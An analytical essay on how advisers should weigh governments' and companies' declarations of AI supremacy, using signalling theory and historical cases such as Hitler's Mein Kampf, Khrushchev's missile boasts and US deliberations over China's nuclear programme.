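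A statement reveals more about intent when the speaker loses something by making it or by failing to follow through. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, lists five common ways to arrange this: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and creating a domestic political penalty for failing to follow through. He distinguishes between tying hands, where the leader suffers later if he breaks his word, and sinking costs, where he bears the costs in advance whatever happens. In his models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argues that mobilisation does both, because a government has to pay for it whatever happens and it improves the odds of winning a war. When he accounts for both effects, some governments do bluff, so even an expensive signal doesn't prove intent.

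Even enormous spending on AI is a poor signal of a bid for dominance, because a company that only wants to sell office software also needs data centres and expects to earn the money back. To tell the two apart, an adviser needs to find a financial loss that a government would accept only if it sought dominance. For example, if a government took over most of its best laboratories' computing capacity for research it never meant to sell, it would give up revenue that a commercial programme would keep.

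Fearon's theory also concerns governments that want others to believe them, such as those making threats. A government trying to gain a permanent lead in AI may prefer that nobody notices until it is too late to stop it, so the most revealing evidence of its intent may be something it tried to hide.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's 1995 article to a race for superintelligence. It gives more weight to his other main explanation for war, the commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself to keep a bargain that it will later be strong enough to break. That problem would explain Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that assurances of peaceful purposes would not reassure a rival. Still, intentions affect how much danger governments will tolerate. The United States has lived for decades with British nuclear weapons that could destroy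 American cities, but it would not accept the same arsenal in a government it distrusted.

### The price of breaking a public promise

A public declaration might make it harder for a leader to back down if voters punish leaders who don't keep their word. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost. Tomz (2007) tested for it with survey experiments in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. His main experiment gave 1,127 American adults a story about a country invading its neighbour. In one version, the president said that the United States would stay out. In another, he threatened to push the invaders out but didn't act. In both, the United States sent no troops and the invader won. About 49 per cent of respondents disapproved of the president who had made the empty threat, against 33 per cent for the president who had stayed out from the start.

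Because Tomz assigned the versions at random, he could attribute the 16-point gap to what the president had said. He also varied the invader's motives, power and other details, and the penalty appeared across a wide range of conditions. It was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down, and especially large among politically active citizens. Tomz found preliminary evidence that people cared about the damage to the country's or the leader's reputation.

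Robert Trager, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, objects that Tomz did not compare the political penalty for backing down with the penalty for going to war. A president who would lose 16 points by retreating but 25 by fighting an unpopular war would do better to retreat, and an adversary who understood this would not believe the threat. Trager's experiments therefore measured approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. Tomz's comparison is also ambiguous because some respondents may have disliked the president for threatening war at all. Their disapproval would appear in the 16 points even if they did not mind his breaking his word.

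Declarations of AI supremacy probably commit a leader less than the threat in Tomz's story did. His respondents could see that the president had said one thing and done another. But a leader who promises that the country will lead in AI can nearly always find some measure on which it does, and can switch to another if the country falls behind. Promising a particular system by a particular date would be riskier for the leader.

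### Reasons to boast without meaning it

Admitting to a dangerous ambition may seem to go against a government's interest, but often it serves the speaker perfectly well.

Voters like to hear that their country will win, and most cannot check whether the government is trying. A politician who declines to promise leadership gives opponents something to attack. In March 2000 the European Union's heads of government, meeting in Lisbon, adopted the goal of making the Union "the most competitive and dynamic knowledge-based economy in the world" by 2010. The Union missed its main targets for employment and research spending, and it is hard to name a leader who lost office as a result. Foreign governments did not treat the goal as a threat, although taken literally it declared an ambition for economic supremacy.

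Company heads have similar reasons to impress investors, and American law gives them considerable room to exaggerate. A false statement to investors breaks federal securities law only if it is material, meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Courts treat vague praise and optimism as puffery, which is talk too general for anyone to rely on. In *ECA v. JP Morgan Chase* (2009), a federal appeals court in New York held that the bank's statements that its risk management was "highly disciplined" and that it "set the standard" for integrity were puffery. Since 1995 a statute has also protected many forecasts by public companies if they are accompanied by meaningful warnings. An executive who tells shareholders that his company will lead the world in AI therefore runs little legal risk if it doesn't.

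An executive runs more risk by making a specific false claim about what the company already does than by declaring an ambition. Regulators call exaggerated claims about the use of AI "AI washing". In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, had agreed to pay a combined $400,000 to settle such cases. The SEC found that Delphia had claimed to feed clients' data into AI that chose investments, when it had no such capability, and that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the prosecutors, contractors in the Philippines completed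 them by hand.

A company's claim about its present products therefore gives the adviser somewhat better evidence than a claim about its future, because lying about products can cost money or lead to prison, though people evidently lie anyway. The cases concern whether AI existed or worked as described, so they don't help the adviser judge whether an executive who says he wants to dominate the industry really wants to. A foreign ministry that treats such a remark as a strategic plan is trusting it more than an American court would expect a shareholder to.

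A government may also boast to improve its position in a negotiation. If it can convince others that its lead is permanent, undecided countries may buy its chips and adopt its models, and a rival may settle for worse terms. A government that is behind may claim to be catching up in order to persuade its rival that export controls have failed. An agency that wants a larger budget has the opposite incentive, so a country may boast to other governments while one of its agencies warns the legislature that the other side is about to win.

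### When a boast becomes a programme

A leader's declaration can matter even if it is insincere, because other people act on it. On 25 May 1961, John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. At that point one American had been to space, for about fifteen minutes. Kennedy gave up little by asking, but his request gave NASA a deadline and Congress a reason to vote money. That money gave contractors and their home districts an interest in continuing. NASA's annual budget rose from under $1 billion in 1961 to more than $5 billion in 1965.

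Kennedy's enthusiasm was narrower than the speech suggested. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, he told NASA's administrator that he was "not that interested in space" and that beating the Soviet Union was what mattered. In September 1963, he proposed at the United Nations that the two countries go to the Moon together. The American programme carried on after his death and reached the Moon in 1969, so a Soviet analyst who had correctly judged Kennedy's feelings about space would have predicted the wrong result.

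The same thing could happen with AI. A president might announce a race for dominance to please voters. Ministries might then write plans around the phrase, officials might compete for the funds, and a successor might inherit a programme that the president never seriously intended. An adviser who correctly dismissed the declaration as campaign talk could therefore find, three years later, that it had become policy. She could set a date to review budgets, appointments and agency plans, which would show whether anyone had acted on the speech. A boast is worth watching because it may become a programme, but that possibility is a weak reason for an immediate threat, since most official goals never receive funding close to Apollo's.

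### What leaders and intelligence services rely on

In practice, governments often give weight to talk that they should ignore according to the theory. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) uses more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine how Britain judged Nazi Germany's intentions before the Second World War, and how the Carter and second Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union's. It compares three explanations. The first is that observers infer intentions from an adversary's military capabilities, and the second is that they infer them from costly actions such as invasions and arms treaties. The third is that attention is selective, so leaders notice what is vivid to them and fits their expectations, while intelligence services concentrate on what they have the expertise to measure.

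The evidence best fitted selective attention, the idea that leaders and intelligence services judge an adversary's intentions by different signs. Leaders relied heavily on their impressions of the people they met. After talks with Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote that he seemed "a man who could be relied upon". Ronald Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, changed their view of Soviet intentions largely through meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev. Intelligence services judged intentions by counting weapons. In joint estimates during 1987 and 1988, American agencies still described Gorbachev's initiatives as tactical, and in an estimate published five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

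Even actions that required sacrifice did not make American officials agree about Soviet intentions. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan transformed Jimmy Carter's view of Moscow, but his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, continued to see the Soviets as opportunists. Gorbachev's concessions did not change the view of Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary. Officials tended to interpret the same event to fit the beliefs they brought into office.

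Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish whose judgements were correct, so her study cannot show that personal impressions are worse than counting weapons. Relying on such impressions failed Chamberlain disastrously but seems to have served Reagan better than his intelligence agencies' estimates would have. Her cases all involve Western democracies judging authoritarian rivals. She also set aside public statements that could create audience costs, and much of her evidence about cheap talk concerns private assurances, which a leader may find more persuasive than a speech.

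Her findings nonetheless suggest that ministers' impressions of a rival leader will affect how they read the adviser's report. Ministers who have met him or watched him boast on television will probably give the boast too much weight if they already distrust him, and too little if they like him. The intelligence service will send figures on chips and power stations, and may infer the rival's aims from them. Yarhi-Milo found that American estimates could be circular, because analysts projected Soviet forces from assumptions about Soviet intentions, then inferred those intentions from the projections. An analyst could make the same mistake by assuming that a rival has hidden data centres because it wants dominance, then treating those data centres as evidence that it does.

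### An invented example

One way to guard against these habits is to write the estimate down as numbers. Suppose, using invented figures, that before the speech the adviser puts the chance that the rival is making a real bid for dominance at 10 per cent. She thinks that 80 per cent of governments making a real bid would declare that they seek supremacy, and that 60 per cent of governments not making one would do the same.

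In a hypothetical group of 100 governments in the rival's position, ten are making a bid for AI supremacy, and eight of those declare that ambition. Of the 90 that are not making a bid, 54 also declare it. The chance that a government which declares is making a bid is therefore 8 in 62, or about 13 per cent, compared with 10 per cent before the declaration. If 20 per cent of the governments not making a bid declared, rather than 60 per cent, there would be 18 false alarms and the chance would rise to 8 in 26, or about 31 per cent.

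| Share of governments without a bid that declare supremacy | Chance of a real bid after a declaration | Chance of a real bid after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13% | 5% |
| 40% | 18% | 4% |
| 20% | 31% | 3% |
| 10% | 47% | 2% |
| 5% | 64% | 2% |

The result depends mainly on how often governments that are not making a bid declare the same ambition. If every real bidder declared, instead of 80 per cent of them, the first estimate would rise only from 13 to about 16 per cent. A declaration would make a real bid more likely than not only if fewer than about one in eleven of the other governments made similar declarations. If real bidders prefer secrecy, a declaration can count against a bid. If only 30 per cent of them declared, compared with 60 per cent of the rest, a declaration would lower the chance of a real bid from 10 per cent to about 5. Threatening governments over what they say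 would also change these percentages.

The adviser should also count a repeated boast only once. If she treated ten repetitions of a slogan as independent evidence, each as strong as the declaration in the 60 per cent case, her estimate would rise from 10 per cent to about 66 per cent even though she had learned nothing new.

Nobody has measured these rates for AI, and she has no large sample to calculate them from because only the United States and China could plausibly make a bid for supremacy. She can still look for signs of which row of the table is closer to the truth. Britain's 2021 strategy promised to make the country a "global AI superpower", and the United Arab Emirates aims to be a world leader in AI by 2031, though neither could shut the United States or China out of the technology. Governments that are not making a bid for supremacy evidently often promise to lead in AI.

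"Dominance" is a stronger word, but the Trump administration uses it freely. In 2025 Trump created a National Energy Dominance Council and signed orders on "maritime dominance" and "drone dominance". A government seeking permanent control of AI might use the word, but this one would also use it if it wanted only larger exports and good headlines. The word by itself therefore belongs nearer the top of the table than the bottom. A government not seeking permanent control would have much less reason to announce that it was funding the full automation of AI research by a fixed date and would keep the results from every other country. If a rival announced that, the adviser would be right to raise her estimate much further, even before checking whether it had the chips to do it.

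## Hitler's declared aims and the governments that discounted them

People who argue that governments should believe a leader's dangerous announcements usually have Adolf Hitler in mind, and his is the strongest case for their view. In *Mein Kampf*, published in two volumes in 1925 and 1926, he wrote that Germany needed more land in Europe and should take it from Russia and the states on its border. After he became chancellor in 1933, foreign governments whose diplomats had read the book kept negotiating with him. He invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. If those governments had acted on the book in 1933, when the Treaty of Versailles still limited the German army to 100,000 men without tanks or aircraft, they might have stopped him with a small fraction of the death and destruction that followed.

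### Rumbold's despatch

The British government had an accurate summary of *Mein Kampf* within three months of Hitler's appointment. Sir Horace Rumbold, the ambassador in Berlin, sent it on 26 April 1933, and it is the first document in *The German Danger* (1936), the British Cabinet's secret collection of embassy reports. Rumbold explained that Hitler regarded a nation as a community of fighters and pacifism as the deadliest sin. Hitler believed that Germany could regain its lost provinces only by force, that it should attack its enemies one at a time, and that its only possible allies were Britain and Italy. In Rumbold's summary, Germany should drop its interest in overseas colonies and "must look for expansion to Russia and especially to the Baltic States".

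Rumbold also considered why Hitler would publish his plans. He noted that Hitler had written in 1925, when his chances of power were so remote that "he could afford to be candid", and thought he would probably now be glad to suppress every copy. This is a good reason to give a leader's early statements more weight than his recent ones, since an obscure agitator gains little by misleading foreign governments that are ignoring him. But he has other reasons to exaggerate, as Hitler did when he was rebuilding a party that the authorities had banned and violent language attracted followers.

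The ambassador admitted that nobody could be certain how far Hitler would carry out his "fantastic proposals", and he looked beyond the book for conduct that would confirm or contradict them. The campaign against the Jews had begun. The government had closed the left-wing press and punished informers, which made secret arms production much harder to detect. It had given a senior post to Konstantin Hierl, a former officer who had written in 1929 that resisting the Allies would mean "war in the long run". Rumbold's military attaché had just described schemes to give men military training from age 12 until they were too old to fight. Rumbold expected Hitler to repeat his "protestations of peaceful intent" while Germany grew strong enough to act before anyone could interfere. He advised Germany's neighbours to be vigilant and to decide their attitude sooner than they had planned, but he did not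 recommend a threat.

Sir John Simon, the foreign secretary, found Rumbold's despatch "definitely disquieting", according to Wikipedia's *Sir Horace Rumbold, 9th Baronet*. In November 1933 the cabinet set up a committee to study the cost of modernising the armed forces, as the National WWII Museum's *Sympathy for the Neville* recounts, though Japan and Italy also worried ministers. Rumbold had not always been so alert. In the same spring as the despatch, he passed on without comment the German foreign minister's assurance that Hitler showed no sign of wanting a new foreign policy, according to a 1950 review in The Spectator.

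### Public assurances and private plans

Hitler's official statements after he took office were mostly about peace. He took Germany out of the League of Nations in October 1933 with a broadcast so peaceable that Rumbold's successor, Sir Eric Phipps, was struck by "the sincerity of his tone". Phipps reported that most observers in Berlin believed Hitler was sincere, but he had some doubts himself because Hitler had often broken his word. In May 1935 Hitler promised to respect the Locarno treaty, which guaranteed Germany's western borders, and to leave Austria alone, but he annexed Austria less than three years later.

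One of these assurances, a January 1934 declaration in which Germany and Poland renounced force against each other, seemed more credible because many Germans hated it. Phipps noticed that even the Nazi-packed Reichstag received Hitler's account of it coldly. He took the agreement as proof that Hitler would give up some popularity for his foreign policy, and guessed that Germany would avoid deliberately provoking a war for at least a decade. Hitler invaded Poland in September 1939. He had lost some popularity over the declaration, but a leader who planned to fight once he had rearmed had as much reason to accept that loss as one who wanted peace.

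An official who took leaders at their word would therefore have concluded from Hitler's current speeches as chancellor that he was harmless. To judge him correctly, the official had to give more weight to Mein Kampf, published eight years earlier, than to what Hitler was now saying as head of government.

"We cannot regard Hitler solely as the author of *Mein Kampf*," Phipps wrote in November 1933, because Britain would then logically have to adopt a policy of preventive war. He proposed binding Hitler with an agreement instead. Phipps had some reason for caution, since a man may change his views in ten years, but a belief is not false because it would lead to an unwelcome policy. Nor did believing the book require preventive war, since Rumbold had believed it and recommended only vigilance. An adviser who assumes that taking a declaration seriously commits her to a threat will be tempted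 to dismiss it for the same reason.

Hitler spoke more frankly in private on 5 November 1937, when he addressed his war and foreign ministers and the heads of the armed services. Hossbach (1937) wrote up the discussion five days later in *Summary of Hitler's Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services*. Hitler said that Germany's need for space could be met "only by the use of force", by 1943–45 at the latest. He would move against Czechoslovakia sooner if civil strife paralysed the French army or if France was tied down by a war with another country. In any war, his first objective would be to overthrow Czechoslovakia and Austria together. The war minister and the head of the army objected that Britain and France must not become Germany's enemies.

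People who will have to carry out a leader's plans usually hear something closer to the truth than the public does. But the British government did not have Hossbach's record, which became famous when American prosecutors presented it at Nuremberg in 1945, so it was not one of the warnings that governments ignored. The record also differs from *Mein Kampf*. Britain, a hoped-for ally in the book, had become one of two "hate-inspired antagonists", and Hitler discussed Russia mainly as a power that might intervene. Neither of his French contingencies occurred before he took Austria in March 1938. Hitler wanted to take land by force in both documents, but his choice of enemies and his timing differed.

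### Programme or opportunity

Historians have disagreed since 1961 about how far Hitler's words explain his actions. That year, A. J. P. Taylor argued that Hitler's foreign policy resembled that of earlier German statesmen, who had also wanted to overturn Versailles and make Germany the greatest power in Europe, and that Hitler waited for other governments to give him opportunities. Taylor treated *Mein Kampf* largely as daydreaming and the 1937 conference as a manoeuvre in domestic politics. Hugh Trevor-Roper replied that Hitler had set out a programme of eastern conquest in the 1920s, held to it for two decades and then attempted it, and that Taylor dismissed the documents that proved this. Robertson (1971), a collection that shares the title of Taylor's book, *The Origins of the Second World War*, reprints the exchange, including Taylor's rejoinder, "How to Quote: Exercises for Beginners".

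Later research on the conference gives Taylor some support. Wright and Stafford, in *A Blueprint for World War*, trace the meeting to complaints from the service chiefs, who could not get enough steel to meet their rearmament targets. Hitler had not called the meeting to unveil a plan for war, but he could still have revealed his real aims there. The historian Alan Bullock, whose essay Robertson also included, held that Hitler combined fixed aims with opportunism. The 1937 record fits this view well, since Hitler set a firm deadline but was ready to strike earlier.

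If Bullock was right, a government could have learned from *Mein Kampf* roughly where Hitler wanted to end up, but not what he would do next. Anthony Eden, foreign secretary since December 1935, took a similar view when he circulated the embassy reports in January 1936. He told the cabinet that Hitler meant to destroy the peace settlement and restore Germany as "the dominant Power in Europe", and that only the form and direction of the expansion were in doubt. That uncertainty would make it hard to decide where to draw a red line.

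### Whether Britain was buying time

In *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue that British leaders understood the Nazi menace and expected that war would probably come, contrary to the usual charge that ministers failed to believe Hitler. They define appeasement as sustained, one-sided concessions meant to avoid war at least for a while, and argue that a government may make them to gain time to rearm. In their account, British leaders thought that the military balance had already shifted in Germany's favour by 1936 and that British rearmament would correct this by the end of the decade.

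Britain's spending fits Ripsman and Levy's account. Its defence budget grew from a little over £100 million in 1933 to almost £400 million in 1938. When the Munich agreement was signed in September 1938, only six of the 26 fighter squadrons available for home defence had the most modern aircraft, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*. When war came a year later, more than twenty squadrons had Hurricanes or Spitfires. Eden's note also supports their account, since he wanted to speed up rearmament and meanwhile see whether Britain could reach some safe and honourable arrangement with Hitler.

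*Correspondence* (Barros, Imlay and colleagues, 2009) replied to the article in the same journal. There are several grounds for doubting that Neville Chamberlain was merely playing for time. His private judgement in 1938 that he could rely on Hitler is hard to reconcile with that motive. *When states appease* (2014) suggests instead that he wanted to reduce the German danger while his party and the voters gave him strong reasons to spend money at home. Delay also helped Germany, which went on rearming and seized Czechoslovakia's arms factories in March 1939.

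Britain may have been stronger than its ministers thought. Prospect's *Myths of appeasement* argues that British defence spending, adjusted for the changing value of the pound, held roughly steady from 1924 to 1934, and that the country's military aircraft industry was as large as any in the world. The Royal Air Force's estimate of the bombs Germany could drop on England each day rose from 150 tons in 1934 to 700 in 1939, but both figures were for attacks from bases in the Low Countries, which Germany did not have until 1940.

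Ripsman and Levy are more convincing about the rearmament programme than about Chamberlain. To the extent that they are right, Britain's silence cannot show that its leaders discounted the declaration, since a government may believe a threat and still keep quiet while it is too weak to act.

### The Polish soundings of 1933

By one account, Poland did conclude that Hitler had to be stopped by force. Marshal Józef Piłsudski, who controlled Polish policy, is said to have sounded out France in 1933 about a preventive war, and the French declined. If this is true, there was a real chance to stop Hitler and France rejected it.

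In his despatch of November 1933, Phipps mentions a preventive war "such as the Poles and French half-heartedly bid each other initiate last spring". He adds a French phrase inviting the French to fire first, adapted from a famous exchange of courtesies before the battle of Fontenoy in 1745. He evidently understood that each country wanted the other to start. He names no informant, and he had spent that spring as British minister in Vienna.

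Historians have found no written Polish proposal for a preventive war, and much of the case that Poland made one depends on later recollections. Poland did land about 120 extra soldiers at its depot in Danzig harbour in March 1933, and withdrew them after the League objected. This may have been a warning to Germany, but such a small force is weak evidence of a plan for war. People in Warsaw and Paris probably did talk about striking first, though not necessarily because of *Mein Kampf*. Every German government since 1919 had refused to accept the Polish border, which was reason enough for the Poles to be alarmed.

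### The declarations that came to nothing

Jeffrey Record, a defence analyst, observes that American presidents have repeatedly cited the 1930s when deciding whether to use force. They remember Hitler's book because he carried out so much of it. Few people now read the manifestos of agitators who never gained power, or who gained it and lost interest in their programmes. Later Soviet and Chinese leaders also made alarming statements that they did not follow with an attack.

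The German Communists had promised revolution and had won some five or six million votes. Phipps reported from the embassy in October 1933 that their "bloodthirsty talk" had "meant nothing", and that they had not put up the faintest resistance when Hitler took over. But people had believed the Communists, and this had made Hitler look safe by comparison. Phipps described the former prime minister David Lloyd George as a victim of this "Communist bogey", because he was urging support for Hitler as the only alternative to communism in Germany.

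Hitler, too, acted on only some of his stated aims. Rumbold noted that the Nazis had already dropped several clauses of their twenty-five-point programme as utopian or out of date. Hitler had condemned an alliance with Russia in print, but he signed a pact with Stalin in August 1939. Rumbold guessed correctly which aims were serious, partly because Hitler insisted that they could never change and partly because the government was acting on them.

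Hitler's case shows that a leader making a real bid for dominance may announce it years beforehand. But the adviser's estimate depends most on how often leaders without such a plan talk the same way, and this single case provides almost no information about that.

### What a threat would have required

In 1933 France and Britain could make a credible threat, and many Germans expected one. Phipps recalled in January 1934 that cautious Germans had predicted an occupation of the Rhineland, sanctions and perhaps a blockade, but "the Nazis seized power, and nothing happened." He thought that a united front abroad could still stop Germany, but that before long even a threat of force would fail.

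The two governments would first have had to agree on a demand. Ordering Hitler to renounce a book would have achieved little, since he would gladly have done so. They could have told him to stop rearming, which Versailles already required and which inspectors or spies could have partly checked. This demand would have left gaps, since Rumbold suspected that Germany had designed its training schemes to stay within the treaty's articles on recruitment. Both governments would also have needed to be willing to occupy German territory if he refused. France had occupied the Ruhr in 1923, against British wishes, and had gained little. In 1933 many in Britain thought the treaty was too harsh and that Germany deserved equality in arms.

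By March 1936, disbelief in Hitler's aims was no longer the main obstacle to acting against him. Eden had put the evidence of those aims before the cabinet seven weeks before German troops marched into the demilitarised Rhineland. The march openly violated two treaties and gave France and Britain far stronger grounds for acting than anything in *Mein Kampf*. They protested but did not use force. French commanders overestimated the German troops and would not move without a large mobilisation. Italy, which had guaranteed Locarno alongside Britain, had fallen out with both countries over its invasion of Ethiopia. Much of the British public saw the Germans as merely reoccupying their own territory. A minister who fully believed *Mein Kampf* would still have needed a willing ally, an army ready to move and public support.

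## Soviet missile boasts and Mao's talk of nuclear war

Between 1957 and 1964, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and the Chinese leader Mao Zedong alarmed the United States with talk that seemed to threaten war. Unlike Hitler's talk, theirs did not lead to one. Khrushchev claimed to be mass-producing missiles that could reach American cities, and Mao said that socialism would survive a war that killed half of humanity.

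### Khrushchev's missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Khrushchev then falsely bragged that Soviet factories "were turning out missiles like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

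Khrushchev had some reason to think that bluffing worked. In November 1956, when Britain and France were fighting Egypt over the Suez Canal, Moscow hinted that it might hit them with rockets. A former National Security Agency analyst, in a recollection published by the Department of Defense, points out that one Soviet missile could not reach England and that the Soviets had not yet tested the one that could. A British officer told him that the air force nevertheless recalled two of its four squadrons on Cyprus and Crete. American financial pressure did far more to end the fighting. But in *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech*, Mao (1957) told a meeting of communist parties in Moscow that a single Soviet telegram had stopped the war.

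Many Americans believed Khrushchev. Kennedy (1958) warned in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958* that a coming missile "gap" would be most dangerous between 1960 and 1964. The intelligence agencies also expected a large Soviet force, though they disagreed about its size. The 1960 forecasts below come from a CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the later figures from the agencies' revised estimate, now available as the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

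| Estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Agencies' joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

As late as June 1961, the joint estimate for mid-1961 had been 50 to 100 operational Soviet ICBMs. Censors have blacked out the source of the new information, but American CORONA satellites had been returning photographs of the Soviet Union since August 1960. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history by Bird and Bird, credits technology with settling the argument. Most later accounts put the number even lower, at about four. The Air Force, which would operate the land-based missiles the United States built in reply, gave the highest figure both times.

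Khrushchev's statements played some part in the mistake. CIA (1960) analysts studied his public remarks on war for clues to the assumptions behind Soviet weapons programmes, and a CIA (1961) annex includes a section on "Pertinent Soviet Statements" alongside evidence from missile tests. Roswell Gilpatric, who became deputy secretary of defence in 1961, later said that the missile gap had been based on estimates of Soviet goals and plans rather than actual forces (Digital Commonwealth, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric*, 1986).

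The analysts may have been right about Soviet goals. In their September 1961 estimate, they still believed Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs. But they now thought those leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first, cumbersome model and wait for a smaller one. Khrushchev was therefore boasting about a weapon he had decided not to build in quantity, and the boast concealed that decision. He did have a large force of medium-range missiles. The same estimate puts the number of launchers at 250 to 300, most of them within range of Western Europe.

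### What the boasts cost him

*Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965) treats the Soviet missile claims as an attempt to deceive the West for political gain. The Soviets gained little. In November 1958 Khrushchev demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin within six months, but they stayed and he let the deadline pass.

Meanwhile the United States expanded its arsenal. After Sputnik, an advisory panel urged President Dwight Eisenhower to spend about $44 billion more on defence over five years, roughly one year's defence budget. Eisenhower accepted only part of this, but Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and sped up the Minuteman and Polaris programmes once in office. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen and 41 missile submarines. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that year that it would not have needed so large an arsenal if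 it had known more about Soviet plans.

Khrushchev's boasts were only one cause of the American missile build-up. Sputnik would have alarmed Americans even if he had said nothing, and Kennedy's administration continued the build-up after it knew that the missile gap did not exist. But Khrushchev had spent four years giving Americans reasons to build more missiles. A leader who exaggerates a lead risks making his rival work harder, so a government with a real but fragile lead may not want to advertise it.

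Gilpatric recalled in an interview held by WGBH that he and McNamara had concluded by February or March 1961 that the missile gap was in America's favour. McNamara told reporters this, which embarrassed the White House. On 21 October Gilpatric made the case publicly in a speech to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia, which Kennedy and the State Department had approved, according to Time's *Our Real Strength*. In the extract in Realtime1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman*, he said that Americans did not have to "accept, at face value, the Kremlin boasts" and that a Soviet nuclear attack would be "an act of self-destruction". He explained in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986) that the speech was meant for both the Soviet government, which was again pressing over Berlin, and America's NATO allies.

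The speech ended the bluff, but it also frightened Soviet leaders. The Soviet defence minister accused the United States of preparing a surprise attack. He was wrong about American policy, but White House staff had studied a first strike on the Soviet long-range force that September, and the force's small size made a strike look more feasible. A year later Khrushchev put medium-range missiles in Cuba, which many historians think was partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. An adviser who recommends exposing a rival's false claim of strength should expect the rival to look for a quick way to gain that strength.

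### What Mao said

In his Moscow speech of November 1957, Mao guessed that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, or perhaps half. He said that this "would not be that bad", because imperialism would disappear, the whole world would become socialist and the population would recover within a century. He said he had told Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, much the same.

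The rest of the passage makes Mao sound less eager. He called the prospect very frightening, spoke of a war the imperialists would impose on the socialist countries, and said their aim should be fifteen years of peace. He was also speaking to allies, some of whom he thought were too impressed by American strength. Mao edited a different version for publication, *Remarks at Meeting for Representatives of Communist and Workers' Parties in Moscow*, so a foreign analyst using a printed text might not have had his exact words. Even in the unedited translation, he claimed his side could survive a war but announced no plan to start one.

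### Whether to attack China's nuclear programme

China had been working on a nuclear bomb since 1955. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct how the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered stopping it. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy would find a nuclear China "intolerable". Kennedy's stated reasons were that China would be America's main antagonist from the late 1960s and that a Chinese bomb would endanger the American position in Asia.

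Mao's talk of nuclear war plays little part in Burr and Richelson's (2001) account of these deliberations, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*. It probably contributed to a general belief, which CIA and State Department specialists shared, that Beijing was more reckless about nuclear war than Moscow. The columnist Stewart Alsop gave it more weight. In the autumn of 1963 he wrote of the "madness of Mao Tse-tung" and called the destruction of China's nuclear plants a technically easy problem. Burr and Richelson report that a State Department cable of July 1964 included statements by Mao and two of his ministers about wanting the bomb, but the cable was meant to help embassies soften the psychological effect of a Chinese test.

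The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon a list of options in April 1963. They ranged from diplomatic pressure through sabotage, a naval blockade and conventional bombing to a tactical nuclear weapon on a single Chinese target. The list also included a South Korean invasion of North Korea to put pressure on China's border. General Curtis LeMay, a supporter of bombing, advised in his covering note that using overt force to make China accept a nuclear test ban was unrealistic, because nobody could guarantee that China would keep its word. The chiefs thought that Soviet support might decide whether China escalated or gave way.

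In July 1963 Kennedy therefore told his envoy to Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He said that China would show more restraint once it had the bomb, because whoever lacked nuclear weapons "was the one who shouted the loudest". Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) recounts that William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, had also raised the idea of an "accidental drop", presumably a bombing, on the Chinese plants.

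Taiwan was more willing, and in September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, its president's son, came to Washington and proposed sending commandos. Kennedy wanted to avoid another failure like the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and he asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach Baotou, in northern China, by air without being shot down. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional air strikes, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same targets.

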